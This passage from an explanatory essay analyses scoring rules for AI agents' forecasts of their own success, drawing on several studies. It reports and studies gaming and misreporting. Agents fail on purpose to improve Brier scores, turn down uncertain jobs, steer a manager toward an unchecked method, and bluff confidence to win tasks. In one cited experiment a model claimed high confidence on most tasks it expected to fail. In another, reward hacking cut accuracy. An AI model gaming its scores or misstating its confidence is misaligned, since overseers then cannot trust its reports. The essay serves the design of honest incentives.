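The first part measures how wrong the report is, and the second how unpredictable the event is. If the agent can't change *q*, it can only reduce the first part, so it reports *q*. But if the report changes *q*, the agent can also gain by making the event more predictable.

In the example where *f*(*p*) = 0.30 + 0.50*p*, the correct report of 0.60 has an expected penalty of 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.24. If the agent reports 1 instead, the true chance is 0.80 and the expected penalty is 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.20, the lowest possible. An agent trained only to minimise its Brier penalty would therefore learn to report that success is certain, even though it would fail one time in five.

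Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, found that when an event's chance drifts towards the forecast, forecasters overstate probabilities above 0.5 and understate those below it. Chan proposes a fixed payment combined with audits that are more likely to catch larger errors. The forecaster's pay then doesn't depend on the outcome, so the forecaster has no reason to influence it. But the auditor needs a way to know the true chance, and Chan is unsure how to penalise an algorithm for failing an audit.

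Oesterheld and colleagues show that for every strictly proper scoring rule (one under which only the true credence is best), some *f* has a single fixed point that isn't the best report. If *f* is smooth and drawn at random from a reasonably spread-out range of possibilities, a best report between 0 and 1 is almost never a fixed point. They also prove that, for the Brier score with two outcomes, the gap between the best report and the true chance is at most *L* × |*p* − 0.5|, where *L* is the steepest slope of *f*. In the example, this limit is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and the actual gap is 0.20. If the manager reacted only a fifth as strongly, the gap would be at most 0.05.

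In simulations with five outcomes and 948 randomly chosen reactions, the best reports were on average 0.10 from the true probabilities and 0.15 from the fixed point, measured as straight-line distances between lists of five probabilities. The reactions were linear and invented for the simulations, so the results suggest only that the errors needn't be tiny.

If there are two outcomes and *f* has a known maximum slope, a suitable scoring rule can make the error as small as we like. The reward for accuracy has to grow exponentially with the probability. For example, the agent could receive e^(50*p*) × (1.02 − *p*) points if it finishes and e^(50*p*) × (0.02 − *p*) if it doesn't. This rule is proper, and with *f*(*p*) = 0.30 + 0.50*p* the best report is 0.62, which makes the true chance 0.61. But a small misreport loses about 4,000 times as many points near a probability of 2/3 as near 1/2,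 so an agent trained this way might learn very little about events with probabilities near 1/2. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with such small errors has a similar imbalance.

No scoring rule can do the same for three or more outcomes. If we know only the maximum slope of *f*, some error will remain, and for weak reactions it is at least proportional to that slope. This limit applies to the coding agent's coherence test, which has three outcomes.

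Scoring can also favor one fixed point over another. At a fixed point, the expected Brier penalty is *p*(1 − *p*), so the newspaper's AI does equally well by predicting a run with probability 0.10 or 0.90. The coding agent does better at 0.90, where its penalty is 0.09, than at 0.20, where it is 0.16. But if losing the fast network cut its chance of finishing to 0.05 instead of 0.20, the penalty at that fixed point would be only 0.0475. The agent would then get its best score by forecasting 0.05, which would lead the manager to take away the fast network and make failure likely.

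Developers can avoid these incentives by training the agent to match the results that followed its earlier reports, treating those results as given. This is the repeated correction that led from 0.30 to 0.60. If the process settles, it does so at a fixed point, which the agent hasn't chosen to improve its score. A prediction market with many small traders also ends up near a fixed point, because no trader can move the price enough to profit from changing the result.

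### Conditional forecasts

Asking for a forecast that stays true however the listener reacts is often simpler. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives the example of policy makers who impose social distancing if the forecast probability of many Covid-19 cases is above one half. If there will be many cases exactly when they don't impose it, no single probability is correct. But a forecaster can say that the probability is 0 with distancing and 1 without it, which is true whatever the policy makers do.

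The coding agent can do the same when it will read its own notes, by writing that its chance of finishing is 0.50 with the full check and 0.90 without it. This works only if the forecast affects the result solely through whether the agent runs the full check. If reading 0.90 also made the agent careless in other ways, the second number could still be wrong. Boeken and colleagues prove that when we know only which variables influence which, a restriction of this kind is needed to guarantee that a correct forecast exists.

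When a forecast affects which method is chosen, ordinary scoring can reward false answers, because only the chosen method's result is observed. Suppose a manager will choose whichever of two methods the agent rates more highly. Method A has a 0.60 chance of success and method B has 0.10. If the agent reports both correctly, the manager chooses A, and the agent's expected Brier penalty is 0.24. If it reports 0 for A and 0.10 for B, the manager chooses B, so the false report about A is never checked and the expected penalty falls to 0.09.

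One of the two solutions Boeken and colleagues propose is to give the forecaster a share in the result as well as a reward for accuracy. If the agent gets one point for finishing, minus its Brier penalty, it expects 0.60 − 0.24 = 0.36 points from A and 0.10 − 0.09 = 0.01 from B, so it no longer gains by steering the manager towards B. This requires the company to know what it wants and put a value on it.

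The other solution is to score only the error in the forecast, not the unpredictability of the event. One result isn't enough to separate the two, but with software the engineer can get more. After the agent reports *p*, the engineer could run two independent copies of the job under the same conditions and record the results, *y*₁ and *y*₂, as 1 if the copy finishes and 0 if it doesn't. The product (*p* − *y*₁)(*p* − *y*₂) averages exactly (*p* − *q*)². An agent penalised by this amount gains nothing from making the event more predictable. It also has no reason to prefer one fixed point to another, since the expected penalty is zero at all of them.

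### Competing forecasters

Rubi Hudson has proposed making two forecasters compete. Both give conditional forecasts, and each is rewarded with its own score minus the other's. Making the event more predictable raises both scores equally, so neither forecaster gains from it.

Suppose both forecasters know that the true chances are 0.60 for method A and 0.10 for method B, and the manager chooses the method with the highest forecast from either of them. If one forecaster reports 0 for A and the other reports 0.60, the manager still chooses A. The one that reported 0 has an expected penalty of 0.60, while the honest one has an expected penalty of 0.24, so the dishonest forecaster loses by 0.36. If both report 0 for A, either could gain 0.36 over the other by reporting 0.60 instead. Exaggerating doesn't work either, because a forecaster that gets the manager to choose B by reporting 0.99 has a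 much larger expected penalty than a rival that reports 0.10.

The scheme depends on the forecasters having similar information. If one knows much more about B than its rival, it can gain by steering the manager towards B, where its advantage is greatest. Two copies of the same model would have the same information, but they might also make the same mistakes or settle on the same false report. The difference between their scores would then be zero, however wrong they were.

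## Scoring forecasts of success and comparing them with the record

To find a mistake that two copies share, the engineer has to compare their forecasts with results, because comparing the forecasts with each other won't reveal it. The Brier score is a standard way to compare forecasts with results, but it can reward an agent for failing when the agent controls the result.

### Why the Brier score can reward failure

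An agent that honestly reports its chance *p* of finishing has an expected Brier penalty of *p*(1 − *p*). This penalty is 0.25 when *p* is 0.50, and 0 when *p* is 0 or 1. An agent certain to fail therefore scores as well as one certain to succeed. Most work on scoring rules avoids the problem by assuming that the forecaster can't influence the event. Boeken and colleagues note that McCarthy stated this assumption in 1956.

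If success takes effort, an agent scored only on its forecasts does better by failing. Suppose the company charges the agent in the earlier effort example 10 dollars times the squared error of its forecast. The last column shows the results if the company also pays the agent 10 dollars for finishing.

| What the agent does | Honest report | Expected charge | Cost of work | Total, accuracy only | Total, with payment for finishing |
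|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ordinary work | 0.50 | 2.50 | 0 | −2.50 | +2.50 |
| Hard work | 0.90 | 0.90 | 2 | −2.90 | +6.10 |

If only accuracy counts, the agent does best to idle and truthfully predict that it won't finish.

The agent may also change its plans after making a forecast. If it has reported *r*, its expected squared error is *r*² + *p*(1 − 2*r*), which rises with *p* whenever *r* is below one half. For example, an agent that reported 0.30 has a squared error of 0.09 if it fails and 0.49 if it finishes. If the job turns out to be easier than expected, the agent can get the lower error by stopping work.

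An agent that chooses its own jobs can improve its average score by turning down uncertain ones, without failing at any it could have finished. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) proves that a forecaster with an average squared error of *p*(1 − *p*) should skip every question whose probability lies between *p* and 1 − *p*, even if it knows that probability exactly. An agent with an average of 0.09 would therefore turn down any job if its chance of finishing was between 0.10 and 0.90. Any forecast between 0.30 and 0.70 would make its average worse whatever happened, because the squared error would be more than 0.09 either way. The agent could build an excellent record by accepting only jobs it was almost certain to finish or almost certain to fail.

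### Paying for success as well as accuracy

Developers can remove the incentive to fail by rewarding success too. The agent's reward is then

success − λ × (report − success)²,

where success is 1 or 0 and λ sets how much accuracy matters. The report affects only the second term, so honesty is still the best policy. An honest agent expects

*p* − λ*p*(1 − *p*) = (1 − λ)*p* + λ*p*².

At λ = 1 this is *p*², which rises with *p*, so the agent always gains from a better chance of success. At λ = 2 it is 2*p*² − *p*. An agent with a 0.4 chance of success then expects 0.32 − 0.40 = −0.08 if it tries, and gets 0 if it fails on purpose and reports 0. The agent does better by failing on purpose when *p* is below 1 − 1/λ, which can't happen if λ is 1 or less.

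Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, introduced the version with λ = 1 for training language models. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on questions that required facts from two paragraphs, and sometimes removed one or both. They measured calibration error, the average gap between confidence and success rate among answers given with similar confidence. The calibration error was 0.37 for a model trained only to be correct and 0.03 for one trained with the combined reward, while accuracy was almost the same, at 63.0 and 62.1 per cent. On unfamiliar kinds of question, the calibration errors were 0.46 and 0.21 respectively. The model trained with the combined reward was also more coherent, in that it less often expressed high confidence in contradictory answers to the same question.

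Some proper scoring rules, such as the logarithmic rule, cannot replace the Brier score here. The logarithmic penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, so it has no upper limit. With equal weight on success and accuracy, an agent with an even chance of success expects a total score of 0.50 − 0.69 = −0.19 if it tries and reports 0.5. It would get a better score, 0, by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and reporting 0. With a smaller weight on accuracy, the problem remains, but only on harder tasks.

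Even λ = 1 may be too high in practice. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) point out that the worst reward for a correct answer then equals the best reward for a wrong one, since both are 0 when the agent reports a probability of 0. They trained agents that answer questions by searching a copy of Wikipedia. In a three-billion-parameter model, replacing a reward for correctness with the combined reward cut calibration error from 0.528 to 0.091 on one set of questions, but accuracy fell from 43.1 to 22.3 per cent. A larger model's accuracy rose from 61.1 to 65.2 per cent on the same questions, but fell from 40.7 to 24.4 per cent on questions of a kind it hadn't trained on.

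Xuan and colleagues interpret the lost accuracy as reward hacking, meaning that the agents found a way to score well without doing the task well. But an agent that fully maximised *p*² would still try its hardest, so the problem probably arises during learning. Raising the chance of success from 0.05 to 0.20 adds 0.15 to the expected reward if only success counts, but less than 0.04 at λ = 1. An agent that starts out bad at a task therefore gains little at first by improving, and can quickly raise its reward by reporting a probability of 0.

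With λ = 1/3, the small model's accuracy was 44.5 per cent and its calibration error 0.307. Xuan and colleagues got slightly better results, 45.5 per cent and 0.303, from a reward that gives 1 + β₁(1 − (1 − *r*)²) points for a correct answer and subtracts β₂*r*² points for a wrong one. Any correct answer scores at least one point more than any wrong one. If β₁ and β₂ both equal β, this is the earlier reward on a different scale, with λ = β/(1 + β), which is always below 1. If they differ, reporting its true probability no longer maximizes an agent's expected reward. With β₁ twice β₂, for example, an agent with a 50 per cent chance of being correct should report 0.67 to maximize its expected reward.

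### When a confident forecast wins the job

A company may also use the forecast to decide whether to let the agent do the job. In *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, Lovén and Tarkoma (2026) study an agent that loses points for inaccurate forecasts but benefits from approval. In their example, a manager wants to approve every job with at least a 0.40 chance of success, and approval is worth as much to the agent as a 0.09 reduction in squared error.

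Suppose the manager approves every report of 0.40 or more. An agent with a chance of 0.10 loses an expected 0.30² = 0.09 by reporting 0.40, which is as much as approval is worth to it, so any agent with a better chance will get its job approved. If the manager raises the threshold to 0.70, an agent with a chance of 0.40 breaks even by exaggerating, and only agents with better chances will get their jobs approved. The manager then approves exactly the right jobs, but every agent with a chance between 0.40 and 0.70 reports 0.70.

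The manager could instead make the probability of approval rise in a straight line with the report. Under the Brier score, every agent whose report stayed below 1 would then exaggerate by the same amount, which the manager could subtract. But this rule would reject some good jobs and approve some bad ones. Lovén and Tarkoma prove that, unless approval is worth so much that even hopeless exaggeration benefits an agent, the manager's best rule is not a straight line and makes some agents misreport. So the manager can't both sort the jobs perfectly and receive honest forecasts.

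The exaggeration doesn't harm this manager, but it can mislead a colleague who uses the forecast for a different decision. In an earlier example, booking a standby engineer was worthwhile if the agent had more than a 0.40 chance of missing its deadline. An agent with a 0.45 chance of finishing on time would report 0.70, so the colleague would not book the engineer, even though the chance of missing the deadline was 0.55.

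The manager also needs to know how much the agent values approval compared with accuracy, which is hard to find out when the agent is a language model. Detecting exaggeration from past results takes many jobs. The number needed is roughly proportional to the inverse square of the exaggeration's size, so detecting half as much exaggeration takes about four times as many jobs.

In *The Confidence Game*, Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026) consider an agent whose forecasts nobody scores for accuracy. A user decides whether to give the agent each task or do it herself, and the agent earns a fee for every task it gets, whether or not it succeeds. Its only reason not to bluff is its reputation. In their two-round model, honesty can't be an equilibrium. If the user believed every forecast was honest, she would attribute failures to bad luck, so bluffing wouldn't hurt the agent's reputation.

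In the first experiment, a language model played the agent and was told its real chance of success on each task. It claimed high confidence on 56 per cent of the tasks it knew it would probably fail. In a second experiment, the model judged its own chances on multiple-choice mathematics questions. Outside the game, its average confidence was 0.822 and its accuracy 0.726, a gap of 0.096. Inside the game, the gap doubled to 0.192. Its forecasts also became less informative. Outside the game, its average confidence was 0.285 higher when it was right than when it was wrong, but inside the game it was only 0.139 higher.

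In the first experiment, when the model predicted different payoffs for a high and a low forecast, it chose the forecast with the higher predicted payoff 95 per cent of the time. But its predictions were poor. In situations where the user always handed over the task after a high forecast, the model gave an average probability of only 0.678 that she would.

### How well agents predict their own success

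Models also overestimate their chances without any incentive to do so. In Barkan and colleagues' experiment on 1,140 short programming tasks, every model predicted a higher success rate than it achieved. Most were still better than chance at predicting which tasks they would solve. Among the Claude models, the more capable ones were less overconfident, but the GPT and Llama models showed no such trend.

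Experience of failure helped only some of the models. In the series of paid jobs, Barkan and colleagues chose tasks so that each model could solve about half, and let it see its earlier results. All the models kept predicting success rates above one half. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept only about half of the jobs and made a growing profit, while GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and roughly broke even. The models' decisions were approximately rational given their stated probabilities, so they made bad decisions mainly because those probabilities were too high.

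Barkan and colleagues also followed ten models through 499 longer software tasks and asked for a new forecast after every action. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. Models that reason before answering did no better than the others.

Kaddour and colleagues asked for forecasts at several stages of 100 difficult software tasks. The table gives average forecasts in per cent.

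| Model | Tasks completed | Before the work | Three quarters through | Reviewing the finished work | Reviewing it for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35 | 70 | 47 | 73 | 61 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22 | 99 | 67 | 77 | 62 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27 | 64 | 17 | 61 | 47 |

Gemini's reviewers predicted 77 per cent success for work that succeeded 22 per cent of the time. The agents' confidence usually fell as they worked, but by about the same amount on tasks that succeeded and tasks that failed, so the drop was little help in deciding which tasks to stop. Telling the reviewers to look for bugs brought their forecasts closer to the real success rates. It lowered GPT-5.2-Codex's forecasts equally for good and bad work, but lowered the other two models' forecasts more for bad work. With so few tasks, the larger drop for bad work in those two models could be due to chance.

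Before the work, each of these models forecast less accurately than a suitable constant probability would have. Always answering 35 per cent for GPT-5.2-Codex gives a Brier score of 0.35 × 0.65 = 0.23, while its own forecasts scored 0.33. For Gemini, a constant forecast scores 0.17, while its own scored 0.77. Asking several models wouldn't have helped much either. On 87 per cent of the tasks, all three models agreed before the work on whether an agent would probably succeed, but they were right in only 13 per cent of those cases.

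With one attempt per task, a failure after a forecast of 90 per cent might be bad luck. Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026), in *Blind Spots*, had three models attempt each task 32 times, which gives a rough estimate of each model's chance of success on that task. The tasks were carried out through a computer's command line, and the models made their forecasts from the task description alone. On one task, both GLM-5.2 and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B predicted an 88 per cent chance of success. GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of its 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

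| Model | Success rate, easier set | Overestimate | Success rate, harder set | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 72.8% | 13 points | 62.3% | 15 points |
| Tmax-9B | 55.1% | 22 points | 31.5% | 24 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42.0% | 38 points | 21.6% | 41 points |

All three models lowered their forecasts for the harder set, but not by enough. The strongest model was also the least overconfident. Its Brier score on the easier set was 0.21, compared with 0.30 to 0.40 for the other two. Three models are too few to establish a trend. The models in the two earlier studies are mostly from 2025 or before, so today's best agents may well have smaller gaps between their forecasts and their results.

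Training can reduce the gaps. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026), Qwen2.5-7B stated at every step how likely it was to complete a simulated household task. The model attempted each task six times, and the training rewarded both success and forecasts with a low Brier penalty against the final result. Calibration error fell from 0.42 to below 0.12, and the success rate didn't fall. This is some evidence that λ = 1 need not harm performance, since success and forecast accuracy had roughly equal weight, but Hathidara trained each version only once.

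The trained agent could often predict from the first step which tasks it would fail. It was much worse at distinguishing successful from unsuccessful attempts at the same task. A company could use such forecasts to decide which jobs to give the agent, but they would be less useful for deciding when to interrupt it. Hathidara also found that some of the apparent skill can come from simple clues. In two of three sets of recorded attempts, the step number and the length of the output predicted success better than the trained agent's stated confidence.

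### How well models predict their own conduct

The engineer may also want forecasts of the agent's choices, such as whether it will run the full check. A model might be especially good at these forecasts if it can access its own tendencies directly instead of inferring them as an outside observer would.

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Looking Inward*, used simple questions to test whether a model can predict its own behaviour. They asked it, for example, whether its answer to a prompt would be an even number, or whether it would choose the option that made more money. Then they gave it the prompt separately and checked the prediction against its answer. GPT-4o was right 32.6 per cent of the time at first, no better than always guessing its most common answer. After training on examples of its own behaviour, it was right 49.4 per cent of the time on new kinds of prompt.

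The researchers also trained a second model on the same examples of the first model's behaviour. In every pairing, the first model predicted itself better than the second did. Llama 3.1 70B, for example, beat GPT-4o at predicting Llama by 17 percentage points. This suggests that the examples weren't the first model's only source of knowledge, because otherwise the two models should have predicted it about equally well. When the researchers changed a model's behaviour with further training, its predictions moved towards the new behaviour, even though they hadn't given it examples of predictions about that behaviour.

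This advantage disappeared on harder problems, such as predicting features of a story the model would write. The two smaller models in *Would this change your answer?* had no advantage at predicting themselves either. Blandfort and Pawar, whose models predicted their own broader tendencies poorly, also found that a model's predictions fit other models almost as well as they fit the model itself. When models saw the exact test questions, their predictions had a correlation of 0.27 with their own behaviour and 0.25 with other models'. The average of what the other models said about themselves predicted a model's behaviour better, with a correlation of 0.35, than the model's own answer did.

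These results can both be right, because a model might work out its answer to one short prompt internally and then report a feature of that answer. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that it can't do the same for a rate across many situations, because no single calculation inside the model produces that rate. Forecasting at noon whether the agent will run the check at 5 pm is closer to estimating such a rate, since the decision follows an afternoon of work that the agent can't simulate in advance.

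Blandfort and Pawar also trained four models on records of their own conduct. The models became better at predicting the kind of behaviour in the records, but the training also changed that behaviour. Suppose the coding agent has run the full check on 60 of its last 100 jobs, and the engineer trains it to predict 0.60. If the training makes it more cautious and it now runs the check on 80 jobs in 100, its forecast matches its old behaviour and is too low for its new behaviour. The engineer could collect a new record and train it again, but he would have to keep checking whether the behaviour had stopped changing. Binder and colleagues noticed a small shift of this kind in their experiment, and allowed for it by training the second model on the first model's behaviour after the shift.

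### What a record can add to coherence

Before the work, Gemini's forecasts of success averaged 99 per cent, which would have been coherent with a 1 per cent forecast of failure. But a bookmaker who knew that Gemini's agents succeeded 22 per cent of the time could sell it bets that paid 100 dollars on success for 99 dollars each. The bookmaker would make an average of 77 dollars per bet, provided the bets didn't change the work.

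A larger set of forecasts can fit together just as well and still be wrong. It can even include an accurate forecast of the result, as in this invented example:

| Event | Agent's forecast | Record of 100 jobs |
|---|---|---|
| The agent finishes by 6 pm | 0.70 | 70 of 100 |
| It runs the full check | 0.80 | 50 of 100 |
| It finishes, given that it runs the check | 0.65 | 25 of 50 |
| It finishes, given that it skips the check | 0.90 | 45 of 50 |

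The forecasts are coherent, since 0.80 × 0.65 + 0.20 × 0.90 = 0.70. The 0.70 forecast is also calibrated, but only because two errors cancel out: the agent overestimates how often it runs the check and underestimates how much the check delays it. An engineer who trusted these numbers and made the check compulsory would expect 65 jobs in a hundred to finish on time, but might get only 50. The engineer can find these errors in the record only if it shows whether the agent ran the check as well as whether it finished on time.

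A good record is weaker evidence of knowledge when the agent controls the result. A weather forecaster has to know something about the weather to be right about rain. But an agent that could always finish on time could report 0.70 every day and use a random draw to give itself a 70% chance of finishing. It would be perfectly calibrated without knowing anything about the server. A manager could still plan around its forecasts, but would presumably prefer it to finish on time every day.

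The engineer can make the record harder to manipulate by choosing the jobs himself, so that the agent can't fill it with trivial and hopeless ones. He can also ask for forecasts on only a random half of the jobs. If the agent finishes those jobs less often than the others, it may be doing worse work to improve its forecasting score.

With a long enough record, he can also correct the forecasts. Kaddour and colleagues found that adjusting GPT-5.2-Codex's reviews to fit the results cut their calibration error from 0.42 to 0.01. This kind of adjustment can lower the average forecast from 73 per cent to about 35 per cent, but it can't make the agent better at telling which jobs will fail.

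The correction may stop working if the agent's incentives change. In the experiment by Arghal and colleagues, answers the model gave with at least 0.90 confidence were right 86.8 per cent of the time outside the game and 74.0 per cent inside it. An engineer who compiled the agent's record from ordinary tests would therefore trust it too much once confident forecasts started winning it jobs. He would also stop seeing results for jobs the manager turned down because of low forecasts. To keep the record complete, the company would have to run a random sample of those jobs anyway, with someone standing by in case the agent failed.
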